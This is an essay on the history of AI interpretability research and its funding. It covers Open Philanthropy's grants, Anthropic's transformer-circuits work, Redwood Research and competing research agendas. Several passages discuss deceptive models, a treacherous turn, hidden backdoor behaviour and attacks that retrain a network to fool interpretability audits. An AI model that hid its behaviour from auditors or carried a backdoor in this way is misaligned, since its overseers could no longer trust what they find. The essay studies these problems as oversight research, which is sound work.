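Olah suggested two definitions of deception. Under the weaker one, a model deceives someone if it makes a statement that it internally represents as false. Under the stronger one, the model must also represent another participant in the conversation and aim to persuade them that the statement is true.

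All five questions are mainly about language models, while nearly all the evidence in the text came from vision models. The vision results gave Open Philanthropy a reason to think reverse engineering was possible, but applicants would have to adapt the methods to language models.

### Who got the money?

Open Philanthropy recommended the grants in April 2022. It later revised the total twice, and the list of recipients changed. The 2022 version is Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*. Open Philanthropy updated the amount in March 2024, and Good Ventures, which funded the grants, has the May 2025 version.

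| Version | Total | Named recipients | Interpretability recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $14,459,002 | 24 | David Bau, Eugene Belilovsky, Ruth Fong, Roger Grosse, Monte MacDiarmid, Kevin Wang |
| March 2024 | $15,700,072 | 23 | Bau, Belilovsky, Fong, Surya Ganguli, Grosse |
| May 2025 | $16,604,737 | 24 | Bau, Belilovsky, Yonatan Belinkov, Fong, Ganguli, Grosse |

Four people, including MacDiarmid and Wang, disappeared from the list between 2022 and 2024. They were the only four whom Open Philanthropy had named without an institution, and everyone who remained worked at a university or a research institute. Open Philanthropy gave no reason for the change, but it most likely moved grants to individuals out of this total, so MacDiarmid and Wang may not have lost their grants. The disappearances make it hard to say who received money for interpretability.

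The 2025 version lists six of the 24 recipients under interpretability, eight under truthful and honest AI, seven under human feedback, two under measuring risks and one under "other". Open Philanthropy did not publish the amount for each direction. If every recipient had received an equal share, interpretability would have received about $4.2 million. The true figure could be well above or below that, because projects vary in cost and the list of names may be incomplete.

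Even so, the scale of funding had changed. The first three classes of the AI fellowship had received about $5.9 million across all topics, while the 2022 grants reserved a category for interpretability and paid established academics to work on it.

### What did the recipients work on?

The grant lists don't include project titles, so the best evidence of what the grants funded is in papers that acknowledge Open Philanthropy. Papers from Bau, Belilovsky and Belinkov show that "interpretability" was applied broadly in practice.

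*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) addressed almost exactly Olah's question about how language models store facts. Belinkov was a co-author, and the paper acknowledged an AI alignment grant from Open Philanthropy. The paper first appeared online in February 2022, two months before the award, so the award can't have prompted the research, but it does show the kind of work Open Philanthropy was choosing to support.

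The researchers studied GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model should continue with "Seattle". To find where it recalls this, they ran it three times. In the first run, they recorded its internal activity on the normal sentence. In the second, they added noise to the words "Space Needle" so that the model would probably get the answer wrong. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one piece of the internal activity to its value from the first run. The effect of that piece is p′ − p, where p is the probability of the right answer in the second run and p′ is the probability in the third.

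Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activity at a single place, layer 15 at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Language models of this type alternate between attention, which moves information between words, and feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately. At the end of the subject's name, the feed-forward blocks had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

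Meng and colleagues therefore proposed that the middle feed-forward blocks work as a memory. In their model, a matrix of weights W receives a "key" k that stands for the subject and returns a "value" v that stands for what the network knows about it, so that Wk ≈ v. To test this, they tried to insert a false fact, such as the Space Needle being in Paris. They needed a new matrix Ŵ that returns the new value v* for the key k*, and disturbs the other stored facts as little as possible. The solution is

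Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

where C summarises the other keys, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia text, and Λ is proportional to the gap between v* and the old output Wk*.

On a standard test with 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary retraining on the new fact achieved 99.6%, so the edit's success alone does not prove that the researchers had found where the model stores the fact. The tracing experiment provides separate evidence for the location.

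This is mechanistic work on a language model, but it differs in kind from the curve circuits work. Meng and colleagues identified a location in the model and the broad type of computation done there, then intervened on it, without explaining individual weights. They also began with the idea that a feed-forward block is a memory, which doesn't fit well with Olah's third requirement. But they could study a working language model with over a billion parameters, which nobody could have done by reading weights one at a time.

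Belinkov's later work used vocabulary closer to that of the Circuits thread. He co-authored *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, which is about finding circuits in language models and also acknowledges an alignment grant from Open Philanthropy. The paper appeared in March 2024, more than a year before the update that added him to the list of recipients, so the list evidently lagged behind the grants.

### A grantee questions the tools

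Belilovsky's group worked on vision models, and its results were less encouraging for the method. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) asked whether a dishonest developer could mislead an auditor who looks at the images that activate a neuron most strongly. They acknowledged support from Open Philanthropy but did not name the grant.

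They retrained AlexNet, the image classifier from 2012, to minimise αL_A + (1 − α)L_M. The L_M term penalised changes to the network's answers, the L_A term rewarded changes in which images excited its neurons, and α set the balance between them.

In one attack, they suppressed the response of every neuron in a layer to the ten images that activated it most. For the neurons they displayed, unrelated images replaced almost all of the original top images, while the network's accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point, to 56.2%. In another, they made pictures of goldfish rank among the top images for many neurons throughout a layer. An auditor who relied on those images would conclude that much of the layer detects goldfish.

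Another attack targeted audits for bias. The group chose 200 neurons related to people and made the images that activated them most look more balanced between men and women, but the network's decisions stayed about as biased as before. Such audits are uncomfortably close to the use Olah had in mind, since he had offered bias as the test case for safety audits in general.

The damage to the Circuits results is limited, though. Olah's team also relied on images generated by feature visualisation, and these barely changed when Nanfack and colleagues altered which photographs activated a neuron most strongly. Nanfack's group had not tried to attack the generated images directly, so it did not conclude that they were safe. Early layers, where the curve detectors are, were also much harder to manipulate than later ones. Cammarata and his colleagues had also checked the curve detectors using drawn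 curves and the network's weights, and an attacker would have to fool all these checks at once.

The attack also requires someone to tamper with the model. It shows that favourite images are poor evidence when the developer may be dishonest, but an honest developer could still learn from them. The experiment didn't test whether a deceptive model could disguise itself this way.

Nanfack and colleagues concluded that their results cast doubt on using this tool to build complete mechanistic explanations. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), a paper about the unreliability of feature visualisation, also had an author supported by Open Philanthropy, who was not on the list of 2022 recipients. Its acknowledgements include Olah, for discussion and feedback. Such work does not do what the request had asked for, which was to map parameters to algorithms, but researchers who hope to audit dangerous systems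 need to know when their tools fail.

The evidence for Grosse is only indirect. By 2026 he was working at both Anthropic and the University of Toronto, and his projects for MATS, a mentoring programme for safety researchers, traced a model's behaviour back to examples in its training data. This work can help explain why a model does something, but it does not reverse-engineer circuits, and it may not be what he proposed in 2022.

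### More money, mostly for language models

Open Philanthropy had said it would not renew the grants, but might invite researchers who did outstanding work to apply for more. It reported giving Bau's university, Northeastern, a two-year grant of $562,128 in November 2022 for his research on interpreting large language models. It then paid $116,072 for Sam Marks to work on mechanistic interpretability in Bau's laboratory, and in 2024 it gave Northeastern another $1,095,017 over two years. Together these come to almost $1.8 million, more than the usual limit on requests in 2021.

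Open Philanthropy also made smaller grants outside the request. It gave $70,000 to Neel Nanda for independent interpretability research, $50,000 to the research organisation FAR AI, and $230,000 to Leap Labs, which was working on methods that apply to any type of model. In September 2024 it recommended $737,000 over two years for a group led by Atticus Geiger. Good Ventures lists that grant as paying for research, open course materials on mechanistic interpretability and a mentoring programme.

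Other funders that worried about advanced AI also supported interpretability. The Longtermism Fund granted $110,000 to Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas at Harvard, according to the charity Giving What We Can. The grant must have come after 2021, because the fund cited Wattenberg's work on a 2022 study of superposition. It is evidence that the priority spread, but not that several funders had reached it independently in 2021.

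### What the funder wanted by 2025

In 2025 Open Philanthropy made a much larger offer. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) for technical AI safety research had about $40 million to spend over five months, with more available if the applications were good enough. It listed 21 research areas in five groups. The largest group, with seven areas, was "model transparency":

- using knowledge of a model's internals for practical tasks
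- monitoring its internal activity for signs of bad behaviour
- finding the features it represents
- studying small "toy" models
- getting models to do more of their reasoning in written language
- building benchmarks for interpretability methods
- designing more transparent architectures

The transparency group's seven areas made up a third of the 21, a slightly larger share than one direction out of four. But the areas were not equal in size, and written reasoning would hardly have counted as interpretability under Olah's requirements. The eight areas that Open Philanthropy starred as ones it was especially eager to fund are a clearer sign of its priorities. Only one of them, practical applications, was in the transparency group. Four were among the five areas on adversarial testing, where researchers try to make a model misbehave or to detect misbehaviour.

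Open Philanthropy's reason was that interpretability had so far had few real-world uses and had beaten "black-box" methods in few cases. A black-box method uses only a model's inputs and outputs, or retrains the model without trying to understand it. *TAIS RFP* (2025), Open Philanthropy's detailed guide to the 21 areas, required applicants who wanted to apply interpretability to compare their technique with the strongest black-box alternative. It gave the example of an attempt to reduce a model's bias by adjusting its internal features, which had worked no better than careful prompting. Open Philanthropy also said that, as far as it knew, monitoring a model's internal activity had not yet proved useful for realistic oversight.

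Nobody had to meet such a standard in 2021. Olah wanted rigorous explanations of small parts of a network, whether or not they were immediately useful, because he hoped they would add up to full understanding. In 2025 Open Philanthropy was willing to fund "useful kludges" as well as deeper methods.

Open Philanthropy was still interested in basic research, including some of the problems Olah had listed. For superposition, researchers now had sparse autoencoders, which are secondary networks that learn to rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a very large collection. This comes close to the "unfolding" Olah had hoped for, and Open Philanthropy called this family of methods a significant breakthrough. But it also noted that sparse autoencoders leave persistent errors that seem to matter, that some of their features are not clean, and that they may break a general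 feature into many overly specific ones. It asked applicants to look for alternatives and to say which of these limitations they meant to address.

Complete reverse engineering remained a goal mainly for toy models, small networks that researchers train on artificial tasks. Open Philanthropy wanted more of this work to provide examples of success and test beds for new methods. It also wanted benchmarks, because researchers still disagreed about how to measure progress and what evidence would justify a claim about a model's internals.

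Olah was willing to count a specially designed transparent network as a milestone. In 2025 Open Philanthropy set a high bar for such designs and advised applicants with other options to choose something else. It wrote that the idea had "exerted an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability". Research in a separate group of areas, called "trust from first principles", was meant to provide the safety benefits of interpretability without anyone having to understand a particular model in full detail. One of the group's two areas, also starred, covered using a model's internals to estimate the probability of bad behaviour too rare to find by sampling.

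## Which new organisations made interpretability part of their research?

Most of the researchers Open Philanthropy funded through its request for proposals worked at universities. But Chris Olah, who wrote the request's text on interpretability, was by then at Anthropic, an AI company less than a year old. Two nonprofits, Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, also started work around 2021. Of the three organisations, only Anthropic made interpretability one of its main aims from the beginning.

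### From OpenAI to Anthropic

OpenAI (2020) announced on 29 December 2020 that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving. He and "a handful" of colleagues were planning a project that would probably involve more research and less product development. OpenAI did not mention interpretability.

Olah, a lead author with Amodei on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", left at about the same time. He led OpenAI's interpretability team until that December, according to the introduction to *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. Commenters under *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, a forum post from the time, used Twitter posts and LinkedIn profiles to compile a longer list of departures, which included Jack Clark, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Dario's sister, Daniela Amodei. Most people on the list later worked at Anthropic.

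Not all of Olah's team followed him to Anthropic. The company's first major interpretability paper has 25 authors, but Gabriel Goh and Nick Cammarata, who had led the articles on CLIP and the curve detectors, are not among them, although both appear in its acknowledgements. Nine of the 25 are on the commenters' list. Anthropic seems to have gained the leader of the Circuits work and people who had built large language models, a good combination for moving that work from vision to language.

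Anthropic (2021) announced on 28 May that it had raised $124 million. It listed seven pieces of its team's earlier research, including "Circuit-Based Interpretability" and "Multimodal Neurons", the CLIP study. It wanted to build large AI systems that were "steerable, interpretable, and robust". It planned to make large models more reliable, develop tools to make them more interpretable, and build human feedback more tightly into their development and use.

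Anthropic gave few details of how it would do any of this, as a reporter complained in Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup*. Daniela Amodei, its president, said the company would concentrate on research for a few months and hoped to share more later in the year.

Olah said more in his interview that August. The best outcome he could imagine was understanding a very powerful AI system completely and being confident that nothing in it was unsafe. If that was too ambitious, researchers might understand one part well enough to tell whether the system was being manipulative. Failing that, they might catch problems only some of the time, which could still show how common safety problems were becoming as models grew. He added that he did not have a very confident view of what the safety problem was and had often been wrong about it.

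In July, Distill, the journal that had published the vision work, announced a hiatus because its editors were no longer sure that running a journal made more sense than encouraging authors to self-publish (Distill, 2021). Olah's new group published its own work on a website called the Transformer Circuits Thread.

### Taking circuits to language models

The transformer is the type of neural network behind GPT-3 and most other large language models. In its summary of the new project, quoted in the forum post *Transformer Circuits*, Anthropic asked whether people could reverse engineer these models into understandable programs, and answered, "Inspired by the Distill Circuits Thread, we're going to try."

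Elhage, Nanda and colleagues published the first paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, on 22 December 2021. They started with very simple models that had at most two layers, compared with 96 in GPT-3, and that used attention without feed-forward blocks.

A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. Every layer reads these lists and adds its results to them. An attention layer contains several "heads" that work side by side, and each head moves information from some tokens to others. If xᵢ is the list for token i, the head gives each token j up to that point a score of

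xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ

and converts the scores into shares Aᵢⱼ that add up to 1. It then adds Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ to the list for token i. The weights in W_QK determine where the head looks, and those in W_OV determine what it copies from there. Elhage and colleagues realised that they could study the two separately, as two circuits.

They could then multiply these weights by the ones that turn tokens into numbers and numbers back into predictions. The resulting tables show, for instance, how much looking back at one word raises the probability that another comes next. A person can read such a table much like the grid of weights between the wheel and car neurons.

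Transformers were in one respect easier to analyse than InceptionV1, where multiplying weights across an intermediate step had given only an approximation. In an attention-only transformer, layers pass information to each other only by addition, so the multiplication is almost exact once the researchers know which positions each head attends to. The remaining complication is a rescaling step, which they set aside.

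The researchers started with a model with no layers, which can only predict each token from the one before it, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A model with one layer can also use an earlier token to adjust its prediction. In a model with two layers, attention heads in the second layer can build on the results of heads in the first. The researchers found what they called induction heads in these two-layer models.

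Suppose a story mentions "Captain Reyes" and later uses the word "Captain" again. A head in the first layer has already added information to each token about the token before it, so the list for "Reyes" records that "Captain" came before it. At the second "Captain", an induction head in the second layer uses this information to find "Reyes", the token that followed the first "Captain", and makes the model more likely to predict it next.

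The researchers might still have been reading too much into a few sentences. To check, they gave the model a random sequence of tokens, repeated three times. Knowing which words usually go together doesn't help with such text, but the induction heads still attended to the right earlier tokens. This is a strong test because it follows from the proposed algorithm and depends very little on ordinary language.

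Elhage and colleagues also checked the weights. If the explanation was right, one circuit in each induction head should match identical tokens and the other should copy the token the head attends to. They measured both tendencies using eigenvalues, which summarise how a matrix stretches or reverses different directions. The induction heads scored at the extreme on both, but the researchers were not sure that this was the best measure.

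The researchers later found a bug in the software behind one diagram. The corrected diagram showed more interaction between heads than they had reported. Two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to several recent tokens, not only the previous one. The basic explanation still held, but even this tiny model was more complicated than they had first described.

### The neurons did not carry over

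The vision researchers had started with neurons they could understand and then traced the weights between them. Elhage and colleagues couldn't do this for language models because they had struggled to work out what most of the neurons in the feed-forward blocks responded to. The exceptions were neurons about 5% of the way through a model, which often responded to groups of short phrases with similar meanings.

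This was a serious limitation because feed-forward blocks contain two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Many attention heads interact with those blocks, so researchers could not count on understanding the remaining third either. Elhage and colleagues called the gap a major weakness and wrote that the clearest way forward would require neurons that people could interpret individually. Language model researchers kept the vision work's aim of reverse engineering and its practice of reading algorithms from weights, but they mostly lacked the interpretable neurons that had made that work possible.

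The team suspected superposition. In notes added in February 2023, Olah wrote that other researchers had since found strong evidence that typical neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things. He was "relieved" his group was not alone in seeing this. Several researchers had also reproduced the general results on induction heads.

The paper's other major claim was that large models form many induction heads, and that these heads seem to be a central driver of in-context learning, a model's ability to improve its predictions using earlier parts of the text. This bears directly on one of Olah's five questions for Open Philanthropy, about how a model picks up a new task from examples in its input. But Elhage and colleagues gave little evidence for the claim in this paper and left that to a later one.

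### How much of Anthropic's money went to interpretability?

In 2022 Anthropic announced that it had raised another $580 million. It reported progress in "mathematically reverse engineering the behavior of small language models" and said it had begun to understand the source of pattern-matching in large ones. This is a fair summary of the work on induction heads, though the small models were smaller than many readers would have guessed. Anthropic also intended to use interpretability to look inside models and confirm that their safeguards worked.

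Investors paid $704 million for stakes in Anthropic across the two rounds. Anthropic published no figure for what it spent on interpretability, so this total can't be meaningfully compared with the roughly $4.2 million that the subject may have received from Open Philanthropy's 2022 alignment grants.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first funding round, and Sam Bankman-Fried, head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the second. Anthropic said it would use the first round for computationally intensive research on large AI systems, and the second to build large-scale experimental infrastructure. Neither announcement indicates that the investors reserved any of the money for interpretability, and Anthropic was also working on human feedback, making models "helpful and harmless", policy, and the effects of AI on society.

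The number of people involved is a better guide. Elhage and colleagues credit the framework mainly to conversations and experiments among Nelson Elhage, Catherine Olsson, Neel Nanda and Olah. Anthropic had about 40 staff when it made its second announcement, so these four were perhaps a tenth of the company, although the dates don't quite match and others contributed ideas and writing.

Even a full set of accounts might not show how much Anthropic spent on interpretability, because its interpretability researchers needed models trained on systems that most of the technical staff had helped build. Access to these models was a practical advantage of working at a company like Anthropic. Elhage also led the development of Garcon, a tool that gives researchers access to the internal activity of models of any size. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" used tiny models as examples,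 but experiments on large models had informed its framework.

Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation paid for Open Philanthropy's grants, also invested in Anthropic's first round. His investment and those grants were therefore not independent judgements that interpretability deserved more attention.

Anthropic has remained committed to interpretability. Olah was still its interpretability research lead in June 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Dario Amodei has credited him with one of the first truly systematic attempts to open the "black box" of neural networks, though Amodei cautions that his own view is coloured by what he saw at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

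### Redwood Research started elsewhere

In October 2021, Redwood Research was a new nonprofit in Berkeley with about ten staff. Its leaders described their work as taking ideas for aligning AI, such as transparency, and finding out how to make them work in practice. They were interested in interpretability, but their first large project was on a different topic.

Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief technology officer, explained in *Redwood Research's current project* (2021) that the group was trying to stop a language model from ever describing an injury when it continued a piece of fiction. The team paid people to label possible continuations, then trained a classifier to estimate whether each one involved someone getting hurt. The system would keep generating continuations until the classifier accepted one. Redwood then planned to train a single model to behave the same way, without making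 its writing noticeably worse.

The injuries stood in for things that a much more powerful system must never do, such as deceiving its creators. The team looked for inputs that the classifier got wrong and trained it further on them, a method called adversarial training. By late September the classifier still made some bad mistakes. For example, it accepted "It had the effect that you'd expect" as an injury-free continuation of a story in which the narrator aims a gun at a man and pulls the trigger.

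This project worked on what a model wrote, not on the algorithms inside it, but interpretability might have helped the team tell whether the model that wrote a text understood that someone had been hurt. If that model had also missed the injury, the team did not count the error against the classifier. To find out, Shlegeris had the model continue the story and checked whether the character seemed injured. He admitted that it was unclear how often the character had to seem injured before he could say that the model knew.

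Redwood took up interpretability later. It identified the circuit that GPT-2 uses to find the indirect object of a sentence, according to *What is Redwood Research's agenda?*, an entry in an online guide to AI safety. For example, after "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to", the model should predict "Anna". In his 2023 notes, Olah described the circuit as a complex one made of attention heads, but pointed out that the researchers had analysed it only on a narrow range of text.

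Redwood also continued its work on adversarial training. Daniel Ziegler, a former engineer on OpenAI's alignment team, was leading Redwood's adversarial training team in August 2022, when Filan (2022) interviewed him about the work in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*.

Open Philanthropy supported Redwood from the start. In 2021 it recommended four grants totalling $9.42 million, after an investigation by Nick Beckstead, who was also running the request for proposals. It recommended another $10.7 million over 18 months in August 2022, and later added $5.3 million. All of this, about $25.4 million, was general support, which Redwood could spend as it saw fit.

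Redwood's main project in 2021 was the injury classifier, so that year's money is poor evidence that Open Philanthropy was funding interpretability research. Some of the 2022 grant probably paid for work on circuits, but Open Philanthropy does not mention interpretability in its descriptions of the grants.

### The Alignment Research Center and the older laboratories

Paul Christiano left OpenAI shortly after Amodei and founded the Alignment Research Center, which worked mainly on theory. In December 2021 it published a report on how to get a model to reveal what it knows. Open Philanthropy gave the center general support in March 2022 and recommended another $1.25 million over two years in November, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center*. These grants don't measure spending on interpretability either.

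Christiano was nevertheless involved in much of the other groups' work. He had suggested a project like the injury classifier to Redwood and sat on its board with Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy. He also commented on Olah's text for the request for proposals, and Elhage and colleagues thanked him, Shlegeris and Redwood's chief executive, Nate Thomas, in their paper. The field was so small that a few people could influence several organisations at once. In October 2021 Redwood's leaders guessed that, to the nearest order of magnitude, 100 people were working on alignment because they feared an existential catastrophe.

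OpenAI kept publishing interpretability research after Olah left. The article on CLIP's neurons came out in March 2021, three months after his departure, and several instalments of the Circuits thread also came out that year. Much of that work must have begun while he was there, so it is weak evidence of OpenAI's plans without him. In the comments on *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, one person responded to the news of Christiano's departure by wondering what alignment research was left at the company. Another replied that Jan Leike had recently joined and would lead its alignment team.

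DeepMind researchers spent part of 2021 searching AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself chess, for concepts that human players use. They relied heavily on probes, which did not meet the requirements in Olah's text for Open Philanthropy. Anthropic's attempt to recover a language model's algorithms from its weights came much closer to meeting them.

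## How did lists of promising research directions rank interpretability?

Several lists of AI safety research directions were available in 2021, and they treated interpretability differently. In November 2020, Andrew Critch gave it a joint top score. In March 2021, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, called it worthwhile but argued for a different direction. That September, four machine learning researchers divided safety into four problem areas, none of which was named after interpretability.

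Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who ran the Alignment Newsletter, reviewed Chris Olah's text for Open Philanthropy's request for proposals in issue 168. He called interpretability one of the few areas where nearly everyone agreed that further progress would be especially valuable. He also thought it had the most obvious route to making a difference, because people who understand a network's algorithm are more likely to catch problems, even when the network is working against them.

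Shah was roughly right about the general sentiment, but people who agreed that interpretability mattered often wanted it for different reasons, and some had quite different research in mind.

### A top score, for reasons of governance

Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, scored ten areas of research and called the scores entirely subjective. By existential safety he meant preventing AI from posing risks at least as bad as human extinction. Interpretability got 8 out of 10 for helpfulness to existential safety, the same as accountability, which covers ways to hold people and institutions responsible for what their systems do. Preference learning, which teaches systems what people want, and robustness to changing conditions each got 1.

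About half of Critch's motivation for writing was a worry that researchers focused too much on one person and one AI system, when the hardest risks would come from many people and many systems interacting. He classed interpretability as a one-person, one-system topic, but it was the only such topic he scored above 6.

Critch's explanation was about governance. Before a government can demand something of AI companies, the demand has to look technically feasible. If the necessary methods are ten years away, companies can dismiss the demand as impossible, but this is harder once researchers have published a solution. Critch thought that preparing such solutions in advance was the most important thing computer scientists could do for existential safety, and that interpretability researchers were already responding to a demand of this kind.

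He expected progress to help in three ways. Developers would be less likely to misjudge their own systems. Outsiders could hold developers to account for the principles a system embodies, perhaps before it did serious harm. Rival companies or countries might find it easier to cooperate and sign treaties. He thought the effect on cooperation might matter most, because institutions that rely heavily on AI could become opaque to one another. He cited game theory work in which players cooperate more when they can partly see each other's reasoning.

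None of this depends on a model that deceives its testers, the extreme case in Olah's argument. Critch also favoured a different kind of research from Olah's. He thought the word "interpretable" was most useful for a system whose structure lets people explain its reasoning accurately without much extra engineering. InceptionV1 doesn't meet that standard, since Olah's team spent months investigating the curve neurons alone.

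Critch listed seven exemplary works on interpretability. Cynthia Rudin, whom he saw as the main advocate of this stricter meaning, wrote or co-wrote four of them. In one, she urges people to stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. The list includes a 2018 article that Olah worked on but nothing from the Circuits thread, although the thread's first article had come out eight months before the list. Critch's score therefore shows that interpretability had a strong supporter before Open Philanthropy's request, but it gives little reason to think that the vision results had persuaded him.

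He also scored how neglected each area was out of 10, giving interpretability 8 for 2015, 6 for 2020, and a predicted 2 for 2030. He expected companies to take it up because understanding their systems would speed up product development. He wrote that he might become less excited about the work if it became entirely commercial or military.

### Cotra's alternative

Cotra began with a gap between what a model seems able to do and what it does. GPT-3 had learned from a lot of text about illnesses and remedies, but when asked for medical advice, it tended to write like a random internet user. She wanted researchers to find out how to get the best advice such a model could give, even when the people training it knew less about medicine than it did. She called this work "aligning narrowly superhuman models", where "narrowly superhuman" means having the potential to outperform some group of people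 at a particular task.

One version of the idea, "sandwiching", works in two stages:

1. Experts train a model on a task. For example, people fluent in English and French teach it to translate between them.
2. People who know only one of the languages try to train a model equally well. They might split up the work, or use other models to help them judge the translations.

The experts' version shows how well the non-experts did. If the non-experts succeed, their method might also work later, when a model knows more than any available expert.

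Interpretability played a supporting role in this plan. After training a model, researchers would try to understand its behaviour and remove faults such as lying. Cotra also suggested that models might explain their choices in terms the non-experts could follow, which she thought might count as interpretability. She wrote that training models to be more interpretable "seems good too", but she grouped interpretability with robustness as "mainstream" safety research and presented her own proposal as having advantages over it.

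Cotra's standards for a good project were almost the reverse of Olah's. She thought a project probably didn't count unless it made a large model genuinely useful at a difficult task, while Olah didn't require a result to be useful yet. They also planned differently for a treacherous turn. Olah hoped to find signs of one in the network's algorithms, while Cotra hoped that if many careful researchers worked on getting the most out of current models, they would first encounter the problem in a model too weak to cause a catastrophe. Her plan relies on weaker models showing the problem before stronger ones can hide it.

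*MIRI comments on Cotra's "Case for Aligning Narrowly Superhuman Models"*, published by Bensinger, contains responses to her draft from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley. Yudkowsky liked the proposal mainly because it drew attention to "inscrutable matrices", the big tables of weights that nobody can read. That is very close to the reason for doing interpretability, which makes the contrast less clear.

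Cotra was giving her own opinion, and said that Open Philanthropy was very uncertain whether to prioritise her idea. By October, Open Philanthropy's request for proposals listed human feedback and interpretability as separate directions, so applicants could work on either.

### Four problems, none called interpretability

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, listed four areas that they considered ready for research:

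- **Robustness**, or withstanding attacks and unusual events.
- **Monitoring**, or detecting misuse, checking predictions and discovering unexpected abilities.
- **Alignment**, or building models that safely pursue human values that are hard to specify.
- **Systemic safety**, or using machine learning against wider risks to AI systems, such as cyberattacks.

Interpretability fits best under monitoring, which includes a topic called "hidden model functionality". Hendrycks and his co-authors give the example of a face-recognition system that controls a building's door. An attacker has trained it to work correctly except when someone wears a certain piece of jewellery, when it lets that person in. Finding such hidden behaviour is much the same task that researchers had in Olah's auditing game.

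Finding such a backdoor is a problem, and interpretability is one method that might solve it. Like "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", with which it shares authors, the paper sorts its topics by problem rather than by method, so leaving out interpretability is not much evidence that the group thought it unimportant.

In their introduction, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that machine learning systems lack modularity and encapsulation, meaning that they don't divide into separate parts with clear boundaries. They expected safety methods from ordinary software not to carry over. Olah's comparison with code review suggested that they might, and he hoped to find modules in networks. The two positions are partly compatible, because Olah wanted to translate a network into something readable before anyone reviewed it. But if networks have no modules at all, that translation will be much more laborious.

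"Neither modularity nor encapsulation" was probably too strong. In March 2021 Daniel Filan, Critch and others had already published a method for dividing a network into groups of neurons, with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. Trained networks divided this way more cleanly than random ones did. A group need not do a job that a person would recognise, though. In October some of the same researchers proposed automatic checks for whether it does, based on how closely the group's neurons correlate and how much the network's performance depends on them.

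The intended readers may also have affected what "Unsolved Problems" included. Hendrycks later said that he and his co-authors wrote it for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. The jewellery example suits such readers because a human attacker plants the hidden behaviour. A sceptic would have to accept several more assumptions to worry about deceptive alignment, in which the behaviour arises without anyone planting it.

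### What a review for donors noticed

Larks, a pseudonymous author, reviewed each year's research to help donors choose between organisations. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, a later survey of the field, lists these reviews among its predecessors. The 2021 edition covers December 2020 to November 2021. Larks organised it by institution and did not rank topics, but gave most papers one of 21 informal tags.

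Seven pieces have the interpretability tag, compared with six for value learning and five for agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they decide. Interpretability was therefore an established part of the subject, though it didn't dominate. The seven are a mixed group:

- the Circuits article on hand-building the curve detectors
- the two papers on clusters of neurons
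- a survey of other people's interpretability papers
- two posts by Paul Christiano on training models to answer honestly instead of telling people what they would find convincing
- a plan to collect stories annotated with the author's thoughts at each step

Of the new research here, only the curve article tried to recover an algorithm in full from a network's weights.

Larks thought "Curve Circuits" was excellent, and was surprised that anyone could explain a network well enough to rebuild part of it. Larks gave the same praise to four other pieces in the review, including Cotra's proposal. The reaction to "Curve Circuits" suggests that the vision work had impressed at least one reader outside Olah's circle. But Larks wondered whether vision was unusually easy, and whether the neurons of a language model would be as simple to visualise. Anthropic's researchers reported this difficulty with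 language models that December.

### Where the writers disagreed

| List | Date | Place of interpretability | What it was for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critch | November 2020 | Joint first of ten areas | Accountability, regulation and treaties |
| Cotra | March 2021 | Worthwhile, but not her main proposal | Understanding a model's behaviour after training |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | September 2021 | Not one of the four areas; closest to monitoring | Finding backdoors and unexpected abilities |
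| Larks | December 2021 | One of 21 tags, with no ranking | Several purposes, depending on the paper |

The sharpest disagreement was about human feedback. Critch gave preference learning 1 out of 10, and his examples of it included a 2017 paper by Christiano, Dario Amodei and others on training agents from human preferences. Cotra wanted to build on this sort of research. Critch feared that progress in alignment would let companies deploy powerful systems sooner, leaving society less time to agree on treaties. Cotra saw making models as helpful as possible as part of the goal, because good AI assistants might help people through a dangerous period.

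Critch's objection could also apply to interpretability, since he expected companies to use it to develop products faster. He recommended it anyway, apparently because he thought better accountability outweighed this drawback. Olah had accepted a similar tradeoff in 2019.

This helps explain why Shah could see agreement on interpretability among people who agreed on little else. A supporter of regulation wants evidence about what a system does, and so does someone training it or checking it for backdoors. But these people would not necessarily fund the same projects. Rudin's interpretable models might satisfy a regulator without explaining anything about GPT-3, and reverse engineering a curve detector does not help with a treaty in the near future.

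The writers also belonged to a small community, so their four lists are weaker evidence than four independent judgements would be. Cotra thanked Shah, Christiano and Hubinger for comments on her draft, along with Nick Beckstead, who would soon run the request for proposals, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Critch helped write both papers on clusters. Larks declared many conflicts of interest, some confidential.

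### Opinion and effort

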